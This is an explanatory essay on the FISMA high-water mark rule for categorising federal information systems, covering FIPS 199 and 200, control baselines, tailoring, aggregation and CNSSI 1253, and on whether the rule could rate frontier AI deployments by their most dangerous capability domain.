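# Rating frontier AI deployments by their most dangerous capability: FISMA's high-water mark as a template

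## What the high-water mark rule is and why it might be applied to AI

The high-water mark rule gives a whole system the highest impact rating that any of its parts receives. US federal agencies apply it to their computer systems. Suppose a law-enforcement agency keeps routine office records, such as room bookings and supply orders, on the same system as a single file on a sensitive investigation. A leak of the office records would do little harm, but a leak of the investigative file might lead to a witness's death. The rule requires the agency to rate the whole system as high-impact because of that one file.

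If the rating were an average, one sensitive file would barely affect it among hundreds of harmless records. The high-water mark rule also fits the way computers work, because the login, the network boundary and the staff who run the machine protect everything on it at once. The agency has to choose one strength for those shared measures, and the rule sets it at the level the sensitive file needs.

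The same rule could rate an advanced AI model by the most dangerous thing it can do. A model that is harmless in most fields but could help someone build a biological weapon would be rated by that ability. It is much less obvious whether the rule would still work when applied to abilities instead of files.

The phrase "high-water mark" is older than the federal rule. In 1969, Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* used it for a running record of the highest classification of any file that a job on a shared computer had opened, by analogy with the ring that water leaves on a bathtub. The computer gave any new file from that job that classification. Landwehr, surveying security models for the Naval Research Laboratory, pointed out that the mark could never fall during a run, so harmless data could end up overclassified.

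### What Congress asked for

The federal rule comes from the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which became law in December 2002. Congress required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, to write standards for sorting all federal information and systems into categories, guidelines on which types of information belong in each category, and minimum security requirements for each one. Congress replaced parts of the act in 2014, but these three tasks remain in the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* section.

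Agencies implement FISMA mainly through two mandatory standards. The first, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). An agency uses it to rate how bad a breach of a given system would be. The second, FIPS 200, is NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006). It sets requirements in seventeen areas, from access control and staff training to incident response and the physical protection of buildings. To meet them, the agency starts from the control baseline that matches the system's rating. The three baselines are ready-made sets of security measures for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. FISMA has no provision for waivers. In September 2026 NIST still listed both standards as final, in their original versions.

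The standards bind federal agencies and cover systems that contractors run on their behalf. They exclude classified information and national security systems. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section includes in the second category any system whose use involves intelligence work, the command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. A payroll system does not qualify merely because a military mission depends on it. State governments and private operators of critical infrastructure may choose to adopt the standards.

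The high-water mark rule applies to ordinary government computing. It doesn't cover many of the government systems whose failure could do the gravest harm, and it covers an AI company's own model only if the model becomes part of a federal system. AI developers or regulators could still borrow the method.

### Information types, objectives and impact levels

An information type is a category of information, such as medical, financial or investigative records, that an organisation or a law defines. An agency can usually list its information types, because somebody decided to collect each of them.

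FISMA names three security objectives, which are the three things a breach can damage. Confidentiality fails when someone discloses information without authority. Integrity fails when someone alters or destroys it without authority. Availability fails when people who need the information or the system cannot reach it. For each objective the agency asks how much harm a failure would do, and answers with one of three impact levels:

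| Impact level | Adverse effect | The agency's work | Money and property | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Primary functions continue, noticeably less effective | Minor loss or damage | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Primary functions continue, significantly less effective | Significant loss or damage | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more primary functions stop | Major loss or damage | Severe or catastrophic harm, including death or life-threatening injury |

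These effects are examples, and any one of them is enough to justify the level. NIST also tells agencies to interpret them in the context of the organisation and the national interest, so a loss that is minor for a large department could be major for a small office. The top level has no ceiling, so a breach that could kill one witness is rated high, as is one that could kill thousands.

In NIST's own examples, which fit the opening case, an agency rates extremely sensitive investigative information high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, and rates routine administrative information low on all three. To get one level for the system, the agency takes the highest rating for each objective across the information types, then the highest of those three ratings.

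NIST explains in a footnote to FIPS 200 that it uses the highest rating because the three security objectives depend on one another, and a compromise of one usually affects the others. Someone who steals an administrator's password, for example, has broken confidentiality and can now alter the records or shut the system down. The federal rule therefore already rests on a claim that the objectives cannot be kept apart. That claim does not extend to the information types, which an agency can often put on different machines.

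### Consequence without probability

All three levels describe the consequences of a breach, regardless of how likely it is. Suppose one copy of the investigative file is on a machine in a locked room with no network connection, and another is on an internet server with a flaw that attackers already know. The second copy is far more likely to leak and so carries more risk, but both are rated high for confidentiality.

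The difference between impact and risk is easy to miss because the statute refers to "a range of risk levels", while NIST defined levels of impact. Risk usually combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and impact covers only the severity. FIPS 199 therefore directs agencies to assess risk by using the categories together with information about threats (who might attack, and how) and vulnerabilities (the weaknesses an attacker could exploit).

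There is a practical reason for this order. The harm that a leaked file could do depends mostly on what is in the file, which changes slowly, while attackers and software flaws change all the time. An agency that had to account for both in its first rating would constantly have to rerate its systems, and would be tempted to rate a dangerous system "low" because nobody had attacked it yet.

### The terms on the AI side

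A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security* (Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies) uses a definition from Anderljung and colleagues (2023), which adds that the model could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier models, but a chess program is not, however well it plays, because it isn't general-purpose. The EU's AI Act has a similar concept, "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. That threshold rises whenever the leading models improve, whereas the impact levels of FIPS 199 are fixed.

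A deployment is a model together with its safeguards, tools, settings and permitted users, so one model can have several deployments. For example, a company might offer a model to the public as a chat assistant that declines questions about pathogens, and offer the same model to vetted vaccine researchers with laboratory software attached and fewer refusals. The second deployment could cause harm that the first could not.

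A capability domain is an area in which a model could enable severe harm. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of such models gives the examples of offensive cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability within a domain that triggers required safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy is an early example of the use of such thresholds. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the policy as a series of levels, each with its own required safety measures. The lowest level covers small or narrow models, such as chess programs. The third covers models that could make acts such as bioterrorism or cyberattacks substantially easier, or that show limited autonomy.

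Those measures are safeguards, meaning anything that makes harm from the model less likely or less severe. Examples are training the model to decline certain requests, a filter that blocks answers about nerve agents, identity checks on users, and security controls that keep thieves from copying the model. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of international findings, safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks.

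Elicitation, finally, means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test. A tester might ask a model to break into a practice network, give it no tools and one attempt, and see it fail. The same model might succeed with a command line, a better prompt and fifty attempts. An agency has no close counterpart to this problem because it can read the investigative file, whereas a developer can learn what a model can do only by testing it.

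### The proposal

The high-water mark rule could be applied to AI by replacing information types with capability domains and letting the most dangerous domain set the overall rating. A deployment rated low for nuclear, chemical and cyber dangers but high for biological danger would be rated high overall, and would need the safeguards for that rating.

Much of what a high-water mark rule for AI would need already exists. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks from their models. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these frameworks most commonly use capability thresholds, which sort capabilities into levels by the potential magnitude of their impact, much as FIPS 199 does with information. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*,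 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that emerging legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold the companies accountable. How a company arrives at a level therefore matters. The high-water mark would add a rule for combining the domains into one rating, which OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, already had.

The rule is attractive because good results in one domain cannot offset bad results in another. It also puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, because one convincing demonstration of danger in one domain is enough to raise the rating, while a low rating needs evidence from every domain. The drawback is the same as with the room bookings. Somebody who uses the model only for spreadsheets may have to put up with safeguards designed to be strong enough for biology.

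Like the federal rule, a rating of this kind would ignore probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk that is useful because it is easier to evaluate. Specialists disagree about how much to rely on it. AIGI (2025), the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, wants developers to go beyond checking whether a harmful capability exists and model the harms a system could cause, with numbers where possible, though it concedes that the error bars for some risks are unacceptably large. In its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, advised against basing deployment decisions on whether estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit, and asked NIST to allow capability thresholds. European law may require assessing both capability and risk. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the AI Act's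 strictest duties apply only to models that have high-impact capabilities and also pose a systemic risk.

Capability also does not correspond exactly to impact. A model that walks a novice through making a known pathogen increases the number of people who could make it, which is partly a matter of likelihood, but it does not make the pathogen deadlier. A capability threshold therefore mixes impact with likelihood, which FIPS 199 keeps separate, so a "high" biological rating does not measure impact alone.

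The direction of the harm also differs, because an agency protects its information from outsiders, while the developer of a dangerous model has to protect outsiders from the model, including when authorized customers use it. The two problems are nearly the same only in the case of model theft.

The deepest difference is that a frontier model's danger lies in the program itself, which FIPS 199 does not require agencies to rate. In a footnote, NIST concedes that programs also need protection and that agencies could in principle categorise them, but for simplicity it assumes that the information types already give a suitable worst case for the whole system. That is reasonable for an office system, where the danger lies mostly in the files. A frontier model's abilities, however, come from one shared set of numbers, the weights, which no one filled domain by domain. Skill at writing software is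 useful to both engineers and intruders. Training that improves general reasoning may raise abilities in every domain together, and abilities that look moderate individually may be more dangerous in combination.

The agency in the opening case can return its room-booking system to a low rating by moving the investigative file to another machine. A developer cannot remove a model's knowledge of biology in the same way, or at least cannot assume that the removal has worked. The federal rule takes the highest rating among parts that someone can list, rate individually and often store separately. Does it still give a sound rating when the parts cannot be separated?

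## Categorising a federal system step by step

In FIPS 200, NIST requires an agency to rate a system before considering security measures. It treats the rating as a job for the whole agency, including its senior leadership. The people running an investigation, for instance, know better than the security staff what a leaked file could do to a witness.

In *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, which NIST issued as Special Publication (SP) 800-60, Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008) divide categorisation into four steps. The agency identifies its information types, selects a provisional impact level for each, adjusts those levels, and assigns the system a category. Before these steps it has to decide where the system begins and ends, and afterwards it chooses a control baseline.

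### Drawing the boundary

FIPS 199 uses the U.S. Code's definition of an information system, which is "a discrete set of information resources" organised to handle information. These resources include staff, equipment and money as well as technology. The definition doesn't specify a size, so a system could be one server and its administrator or the network of a whole department.

Only the information inside a system's boundary counts towards its rating, which gives an agency a reason to split off a sensitive file. FIPS 199 describes that information as whatever is "resident on" the system. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an early working draft of a new SP 800-60, also includes whatever the system takes in, processes or puts out. Under that wording, medical records would count towards the rating of a server that forwards them without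 keeping copies.

### Listing the information types

An agency lists its information types by working down from its mission to the functions that the mission requires, rather than by going through individual files. Stine and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose mission relates to economic development. Its functions might include developing business and industry, protecting intellectual property and overseeing the financial sector, and each of these is an information type. The agency then adds the management and support information that nearly every organisation keeps, such as budgets and payroll.

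Most agencies can find most of their information types in a catalogue. Stine and colleagues based theirs on a model of the federal government's work developed by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. They also provide for types that the catalogue lacks, and for information that a law or executive order requires agencies to handle in a certain way. In the 2024 draft, NIST proposes a new catalogue, drawn partly from a later version of the same model. That version has three layers: ten broad areas of government at the top, then functions, then individual services.

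The list can go wrong through omission. An information type that nobody lists cannot raise the rating, however sensitive it is.

### Provisional levels and context

A provisional level is a first estimate of the harm that a breach of a given type of information would cause, and it stands until the responsible officials review it. The second volume of SP 800-60 suggests provisional levels for common types, with a rationale for each, so two agencies that hold the same kind of record start from the same level. These estimates are rough. Stine and colleagues write that the rationale came from multiple sources and would need several rounds of comment and revision to become consistent.

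The agency then asks whether its own circumstances call for a different level. NIST illustrates this with three lists that contain the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. The lists cover subscribers to a general-interest newsletter, people who have filed for retirement benefits, and undercover law-enforcement officers. NIST says only that the potential impacts differ significantly, but under the FIPS 199 definitions the newsletter list would probably be low for confidentiality and the undercover list high, because exposure could get an officer killed.

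The level can also change as information moves from collection through use to disposal. An agency's internal cost estimate for a contract is very sensitive while companies prepare their bids, because a leak could let one of them price its offer to match. The estimate may be much less sensitive once the agency has signed the contract.

Outside policy can limit the adjustment. Agencies have a programme for "controlled unclassified information", which is unclassified but still needs protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. The 2024 draft quotes the programme's guidance that such information needs at least moderate protection for confidentiality. An agency that follows this guidance cannot reduce the level to low, even if a leak seems harmless locally.

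By the end of this step the agency has a grid, with a row for each information type, a column for each security objective and an impact level in each cell. Only confidentiality cells can instead be marked "not applicable". NIST's example is public information on an agency's web server, which anyone may read. NIST still rates that information moderate for integrity and availability. People could lose money if, for example, someone altered the published instructions for claiming a benefit or took the page down.

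### From many ratings to three, and from three to one

The agency now takes a maximum twice, under two different standards.

Under FIPS 199, the agency compares the impact values of all the information types on the system and keeps the highest value for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST calls these three values together the system's security category.

Under FIPS 200, the agency assigns the system the highest of those three values as its overall impact level. A low-impact system is low on all three objectives. A moderate-impact system has at least one moderate value and none higher, and a high-impact system has at least one high value.

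People often use "high-water mark" for both operations, which makes it easy to miss how much information the FIPS 200 step discards. Three levels on three objectives allow 27 possible security categories. One of them, low on all three objectives, makes a system low-impact, seven make it moderate-impact, and nineteen make it high-impact. A database of informants' names that is high only for confidentiality gets the same label as a flood-warning system that is high only for availability.

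Agencies use the single level specifically to select a baseline, according to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020). Because the objectives depend on one another, NIST grouped the measures into baselines that give general protection at each level. It could instead have written separate sets of measures for each objective, which would have made the FIPS 200 step unnecessary.

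### The acquisition system

FIPS 199 works through two systems, in Examples 4 and 5. Both examples stop at the three-value category because FIPS 200 did not yet exist, but the last step is easy to add.

The system in Example 4 supports large purchases in a contracting organisation. It holds sensitive contract information from the phase before the organisation invites bids, along with routine administrative information. The managers rate the two types as follows:

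| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Acquisition system under FIPS 199 | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The contract information makes the system moderate for confidentiality and integrity. Both types of information are low for availability, so the system is too. Under FIPS 200, a system's overall impact level is the highest of its three values, so this is a moderate-impact system.

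The administrative records don't affect the result. The system would still be moderate-impact if the organisation deleted all of them, but it would become low-impact if the organisation moved the contract information elsewhere.

### The power-plant control system

In Example 5, a power plant uses a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system to control the distribution of electricity for a large military installation. Operators use SCADA systems to monitor and control industrial equipment from a distance. This one holds real-time sensor data and some routine administrative information.

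| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Highest values | Low | High | High |
| Control system after the managers' adjustment | Moderate | High | High |

The managers see no harm in someone else learning the sensor readings. False or missing readings are far more serious, because they might lead operators to cut power to a hospital or miss an overload.

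Taking the highest values gives low, high and high. The managers then raise confidentiality from low to moderate, according to NIST, to reflect "a more realistic view" of what would happen if system-level information or processing functions leaked. For example, a file showing how the control software switches lines on and off would be neither sensor data nor an administrative record, but it would be very useful to somebody planning an attack.

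The system is high-impact both before and after the adjustment from low to moderate, because its other two ratings are high and the highest rating sets the overall level. The adjustment matters later, when the plant decides which security measures it can relax.

### Why a whole system always has something to protect

The sensor data was rated "not applicable" for confidentiality, but NIST does not allow that rating for a whole system, because every system has processing functions and information critical to its own operation that need protection. For example, the pages on a public web server may be open to everyone, but the administrator's password must be kept secret because anyone who had it could rewrite the pages.

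Every system is rated at least low for each objective, a minimum that NIST calls the "low water mark". A web server that held only the public information from NIST's example would be rated low for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, so it would be moderate-impact overall. The minimum raises this server's confidentiality rating from "not applicable" to low, but it can never change any system's overall level, because that level is the highest of the three ratings and integrity and availability are always at least low.

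NIST adds a stricter rule for system information, such as password files, network routing tables and encryption key management material. An agency must protect this information at the level that matches the most critical or sensitive user information on the system, so a password that opens a high-impact investigative file needs the same protection as the file.

### What the procedure leaves out

These rules cover system information but mostly leave out the running programs themselves. NIST excludes the programs in footnote 5 of FIPS 199 "in the interest of simplification", on the assumption that the information types already capture the worst case.

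This usually works for an office system. An intruder who takes over the program that handles an agency's supply orders can read the orders, change them or make them unavailable, and the agency has already rated those three harms for the orders. A separate rating for the program would probably add nothing.

NIST's power-plant example shows that the assumption can fail. The two information types gave a confidentiality value of low, but the managers used their judgement to raise it because of what the system's own information and functions could reveal. FIPS 199 has no test for when to make such a correction or how large it should be, so other managers could have left the value at low and still followed every written step.

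### The rule as a formula

Both maxima fit into one line:

L(S) = max I(t, o), over all t in T and all o in O

The symbols have the following meanings:

- S is the system, as the agency has drawn its boundary.
- T is the set of information types inside that boundary, and t is any one of them.
- O is the set of three security objectives, and o is any one of them.
- I(t, o) is the impact level that the agency gave to information type t for objective o, after adjusting it for context.
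- L(S) is the overall impact level of the system.

The levels rise from "not applicable" through low and moderate to high, and "max" means the highest value in the grid. The acquisition system has two moderates and four lows, so L(S) is moderate. The power-plant system has one "not applicable", two highs and three lows, so L(S) is high.

The agency gets the same result whether it goes down the columns first, as FIPS 199 requires, or across the rows, because the largest entry in the grid is the same either way. Going down the columns first has the advantage of producing the three-value category as an intermediate result.

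The formula covers the arithmetic but not the managers' judgement. Their increase at the power plant concerned the system as a whole, so it does not belong to any cell. The formula also has no term for harm that two information types could cause only in combination, so an agency worried about such aggregation has to raise a value by hand.

### What taking a maximum does

Adding an information type to a system can raise the system's overall impact level but never lower it. The contracting organisation's acquisition system would stay moderate-impact if ten thousand press releases were loaded onto it, but adding one file whose disclosure could get an informant killed would make it high-impact.

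Removing an information type often has no effect on the system's impact level, which falls only when the agency has removed every type rated at that level. A system with two high-rated types is still high-impact after the agency removes one of them.

Low scores also cannot offset a high one, as they could if the rating were an average. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the power-plant system's five applicable values are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 1.8, which rounds to moderate. The plant would then get weaker measures because it keeps some low-rated office records alongside its sensor data.

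The average also depends on the numbers assigned to the levels, which nobody has good grounds to choose. FIPS 199 defines the levels in words, without specifying whether the step from moderate to high is as large as the step from low to moderate or ten times larger. The maximum depends only on the order of the levels, so it is the same under any numbering that preserves that order.

The number of high-rated parts doesn't affect the overall level either. A system with one high-rated information type and a system with fifty are both high-impact, although a thief who copied everything would do much more damage in the second case. Similarly, a high value for one security objective has the same effect as high values for all three. The overall level reflects the severity of the worst single entry rather than the total potential loss.

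Once an agency has confirmed that one value in the grid is high, the remaining cells cannot change L(S). The agency still has to fill them in, because it needs the three separate values for the next stage.

### Choosing the control baseline

The overall level determines which of three baselines the agency must start from. NIST builds each baseline from controls, which are basic measures such as managing user accounts, and control enhancements, which strengthen a control, for instance by logging out inactive users or watching accounts for unusual activity. Account management is in all three baselines, the inactivity logout is in the moderate and high baselines, and monitoring for unusual activity is only in the high one.

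The counts below come from cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* and include both controls and enhancements. Heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022) has the same three totals.

| Controls and enhancements | Low baseline | Moderate baseline | High baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 11 | 39 | 46 |
| Awareness and training | 5 | 6 | 6 |
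| Audit and accountability | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| All families | 149 | 287 | 370 |

When NIST (2025) updated its catalogue of controls in August of that year, it left the baselines unchanged.

Moving from the low to the moderate baseline adds 138 entries and nearly doubles the total, while moving from moderate to high adds 83. Between low and moderate, the number of access control entries more than triples, but the number of training entries hardly changes. Because the acquisition system holds contract information, the organisation starts from 287 entries instead of 149, and the routine administrative records get the extra protection too. These figures are counts of requirements, and one requirement can cost far more to meet than another.

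NIST also publishes a privacy baseline, which has 96 entries according to cyber.trackr.live. This baseline applies regardless of the system's impact level, so the high-water mark does not affect it.

Even the high baseline has limits. NIST wrote the baselines for general-purpose, networked systems with several users. It did not design them around insiders who turn against the organisation, or around advanced persistent threats, skilled and well-resourced attackers who pursue a target over a long period. An agency that faces either will probably need further measures from the catalogue. One option is dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action and is not in any of the three baselines.

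### Tailoring the baseline

The agency then tailors the baseline's measures to the particular system. It can skip rules about wireless networks if the system has no wireless connection. It fills in values that NIST left open, such as how many minutes of inactivity end a session. It can also rely on a measure that another part of the organisation already provides, such as guards at the entrance to a shared building.

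When a required measure would do harm or isn't feasible, the agency can substitute a compensating control that gives comparable protection. NIST mentions using extra physical security in place of a device lock in some real-time work. A screen that locks after a few idle minutes is sensible in an office, but in the power plant's control room it could keep an operator from the controls during an emergency. Locking and guarding the room might protect the equipment without that danger.

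Agencies cannot use tailoring simply to escape an inconvenient rating. They may consider cost and schedule, but they must account for every measure in the baseline, record why they dropped any, and get the responsible officials to approve the result. They cannot drop measures that a law or policy requires for the system. Tailoring also does not change the rating, so a high-impact system remains high-impact however many measures the agency replaces.

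NIST then lets an agency use the system's three FIPS 199 values to downgrade some measures. A measure qualifies if it supports only one or two objectives and the system's values for those objectives are below its overall level. The agency replaces the measure with the version in the lower baseline, or drops it if that baseline has none. A risk assessment must support the change, and the change must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information such as passwords. NIST lists 56 candidates that each support a single objective, which is availability for 39 of them, confidentiality for ten and integrity for seven.

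The acquisition system is moderate-impact because of confidentiality and integrity, but its availability value is low, so the organisation may be able to relax measures that only keep the system running. NIST gives the example of a contingency planning enhancement that is in the moderate baseline but not the low one. The reduction is modest, because NIST lists fewer than 39 of the moderate baseline's 287 entries as supporting only availability.

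The managers' decision to raise the power plant's confidentiality value to moderate first has a practical effect at this step. The plant starts from the high baseline either way, but it may reduce the measures that protect only confidentiality no further than the moderate baseline. Had the managers left the value at low, the plant could have reduced those measures to the low baseline, and its file on the switching software might have had much weaker protection.

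## Where the federal rule misjudges systems and how agencies correct it

Taking the highest rating can overstate or understate how much protection a system needs. In SP 800-60, NIST warns that an agency that rates a system wrongly either wastes security resources or leaves important operations at risk, and that such mistakes compound across the agency. A system is over-rated when it holds one sensitive information type among many harmless ones. It is under-rated when its records are harmless separately but sensitive together, or when it looks unimportant but other systems rely on it.

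### One sensitive part and a costlier baseline

The law-enforcement system described earlier holds room bookings, supply orders and one investigative file. Because of the file, the agency has to start from the high baseline, which has 370 entries, when the office records alone would need only 149. Some of the extra protection is worthwhile, since an intruder who gets in through the booking page might reach the file. The rest does nothing useful for the bookings but still burdens every clerk who uses them.

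Tailoring the baseline may not reduce this burden much. Most measures on a shared machine protect both the file and the bookings, so the agency can rarely show that any given measure is unnecessary.

Moving the file usually helps more. The agency finds every copy, including those in backups and email, and puts them on a separate system with its own accounts and administrators. It then rates both systems, and the new one is high-impact while the old one falls to low. The two can stay connected, because NIST draws a system's boundary around the components that an official approves together and leaves out connected systems approved separately.

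Splitting a system increases the total number of requirements. One system with 370 requirements becomes two, with 370 and 149, and the agency has to maintain a security plan for each. The saving comes from applying the expensive measures to one small machine instead of a whole office, so a split makes most sense when the harmless part is much larger than the sensitive part.

Splitting a system carelessly may achieve nothing. If an office password also opens the investigative system, NIST expects the agency to consider the investigative system's sensitivity when it rates the office system's access information. A shared network stays high-impact because NIST rates shared infrastructure at the high-water mark of the systems it supports. The office records may also be sensitive themselves. For example, a booking for an interview room with a witness's name on it would reveal part of what the agency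 moved the file to protect. NIST notes that routine support information may need a higher impact level when an agency uses it alongside very sensitive work.

An agency that cannot split a system can still rank it more finely than the three standard levels allow, using RA-2(1), an enhancement in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls. According to *RA-2 Security Categorization*, which reproduces NIST's wording, an agency can divide its moderate-impact systems into low-moderate, moderate-moderate and high-moderate, and its high-impact systems in the same way. It can use these ranks to tailor a baseline, decide where to spend money first, and help identify high value assets, the systems that would most interest an adversary or whose loss would be critical to the government.

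The enhancement recovers some of the information lost by taking the maximum. An office system with one sensitive file and an archive of fifty thousand case files are both high-impact, but an agency could rank the office system low-high and the archive high-high. Both would still start from the same baseline. NIST gives no criteria for telling the ranks apart, so two agencies could rank the same system differently.

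### Keeping three ratings instead of one

National security systems, which the two FIPS standards exclude, do not receive a single overall level. They follow CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). For each security objective, an organisation still takes the highest value across all information types, as FIPS 199 requires. It then keeps the three values separate and writes them as three letters, such as M-M-L for moderate confidentiality, moderate integrity and low availability. CNSS explains that this lets it allocate controls more specifically and reduces later tailoring.

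To make this work, CNSS had to decide which objectives each control supports. The acquisition system from FIPS 199, which is M-M-L, shows the effect. It is not a national security system, but if it were, its starting requirements would change as follows:

| Measure | FIPS 200, moderate-impact | CNSSI 1253, M-M-L | Where CNSS requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan | Required | Required | Any availability level |
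| Tests of backups | Required | Required | Moderate or high integrity or availability |
| Alternate storage site | Required | Not required | Moderate or high availability |
| Alternate processing site | Required | Not required | Moderate or high availability |
| Monitoring accounts for unusual activity | Not required | Required | Any confidentiality or integrity level |

An alternate processing site is a second place where the organisation can run the system if the first one fails, and it can be expensive. FIPS 200 includes it in the baseline because the contract information is moderately sensitive. CNSSI 1253 leaves it out because an outage would do little harm, and leaves out fourteen other contingency-planning entries in NIST's moderate baseline, including the alternate storage site, for the same reason.

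An ordinary agency can often reach a similar result by downgrading measures afterwards, but it has to justify each change, whereas a national security organisation never had those measures in its baseline.

CNSSI 1253 is stricter than the federal rule on monitoring accounts. CNSS assumes that insider threats exist in these organisations and that advanced persistent threats may already be inside their systems, so it adds measures that NIST reserves for high-impact systems or leaves out of all its baselines. Because CNSSI 1253 is lighter than the federal rule in some respects and stricter in others, comparing the two sets of requirements does not isolate the effect of keeping separate values for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

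NIST justified a single level by arguing that the three objectives depend on one another. CNSS handles that dependence one control at a time, linking account management to both confidentiality and integrity, for example, and backups to all three objectives. A system rated high only for confidentiality therefore still gets the strong version of every control linked to confidentiality, including those that also protect integrity.

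CNSS also guards against ratings chosen for convenience. Whoever owns an information type sets its level, even if another organisation runs the system. Organisations may not change a system's rating to get lighter or stricter controls, and must tailor the controls instead. CNSS does not accept a lack of resources as a reason to remove a control.

CNSS keeps the first maximum, the one taken across information types, so a single investigative file would still make the whole office system high for confidentiality.

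### Records that are sensitive together

Suppose the law-enforcement agency keeps duty rosters, vehicle bookings and hotel bills on one system, and rates each type low for confidentiality. Somebody who copied all three might notice that one officer drives to the same small town every second Tuesday and stays at the same hotel, which could be enough to find an informant. The high-water mark rule still rates the system low for confidentiality because it takes the highest of the three ratings, even though a leak of the combined records might get the informant killed.

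A maximum can never exceed its highest entry. If H(A) is the impact level for a breach of information A alone, and H(A, B) is the level for a breach of A and B together, then the high-water mark rule gives the right answer only when

H(A, B) = max(H(A), H(B))

Rosters and hotel bills may have a high impact when combined, even though each has a low impact alone. A large quantity of one information type can also raise the impact. One travel record shows that an employee took a trip, but ten thousand might show where an agency is planning its next operation.

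In SP 800-60, NIST names aggregation and critical system functions as the most common reasons for rating a system higher than any of its information types. If a review finds that the combined information is more sensitive than the parts, the agency may need to raise the level for the affected objective and explain why in writing. NIST gives the example of an account number, which is more sensitive when it appears with its owner's identity.

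A system's category may also need correcting later. NIST noted in 2008 that tools for combining data and drawing inferences from it were spreading and improving rapidly. NIST tells agencies to revisit a system's category at least every three years, and whenever the system or the work it supports changes significantly.

NIST provides no procedure for finding dangerous combinations of information types. Ten types can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so no agency is going to rate them all. It has to rely on somebody noticing the dangerous ones.

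In SP 800-60's sample record for the power-plant system, the energy data starts with a provisional level of low for all three objectives. The reviewers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an adversary could use the readings to learn about the military installation's capability, and raise integrity and availability to high, because bad or missing data could lead to catastrophic failures. Without this review, the maximum would have been low for a system that controls the installation's electricity.

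### Systems that other systems rely on

A breach can also do its worst damage outside the system that was breached. NIST gives the example of weather information, which may not be critical in general. But air traffic controllers may use it to guide aircraft, and then corrupting it could be catastrophic. Similarly, a system that holds nothing important may give an intruder a way into one that does.

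The formula for a system's overall level covers only the information inside its boundary. An assessor rating that information can count harm elsewhere, but only if they know who uses it. A weather office that knew only about its public website would probably rate its data too low, so even if it correctly took the highest rating, it would be working from wrong values.

NIST therefore lets an agency raise a system's level for reasons other than the information it holds, such as how many systems rely on it, how visible it is to the public or how much it would cost to replace. The agency can check its rating against a business impact analysis, a study of how an interruption would affect the agency's work. If a system is rated moderate-impact but its owner needs it back within four to eight hours of any disruption, NIST treats the mismatch as a sign that the availability level may need to change.

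Assessors can also rate a system too low by considering only short outages. Most agencies could manage without their payroll database for an afternoon, but NIST considers its permanent loss catastrophic for almost any agency.

### Counts, audits and costs

The most recent full breakdown of federal systems by impact level appears to be more than ten years old. GAO's *Federal Information Security*, a 2015 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, covers 24 major agencies in fiscal year 2014. It counts systems that agencies run themselves and those that contractors run for them:

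| | High | Moderate | Low | Not categorised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 296 | 2,261 | 2,096 | 20 | 4,673 |
| Energy | 6 | 275 | 80 | 227 | 588 |
| Veterans Affairs | 168 | 51 | 5 | 2 | 226 |
| Social Security Administration | 0 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 21 |
| All 24 agencies | 958 | 5,766 | 2,928 | 254 | 9,906 |

Although the rule always takes the worst case, fewer than 10 per cent of systems were high-impact and about 58 per cent were moderate. The Defense Department ran most of the low-impact systems, and outside it only 16 per cent were low. Part of the reason may be that NIST says confidentiality should generally be moderate for personal information. The label "moderate" covered thousands of very different systems, and RA-2(1) can relieve this crowding.

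Nextgov's *High-impact federal systems are vulnerable and under constant assault* (2016) reported that a later GAO survey counted 912 high-impact systems, again almost 10 per cent. GAO's *Information Security* (2016) adds that only 18 of the 24 agencies had any. The government still collects these numbers. The *FY 2025 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025), from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, includes the number of unclassified systems each agency operates at each impact level.

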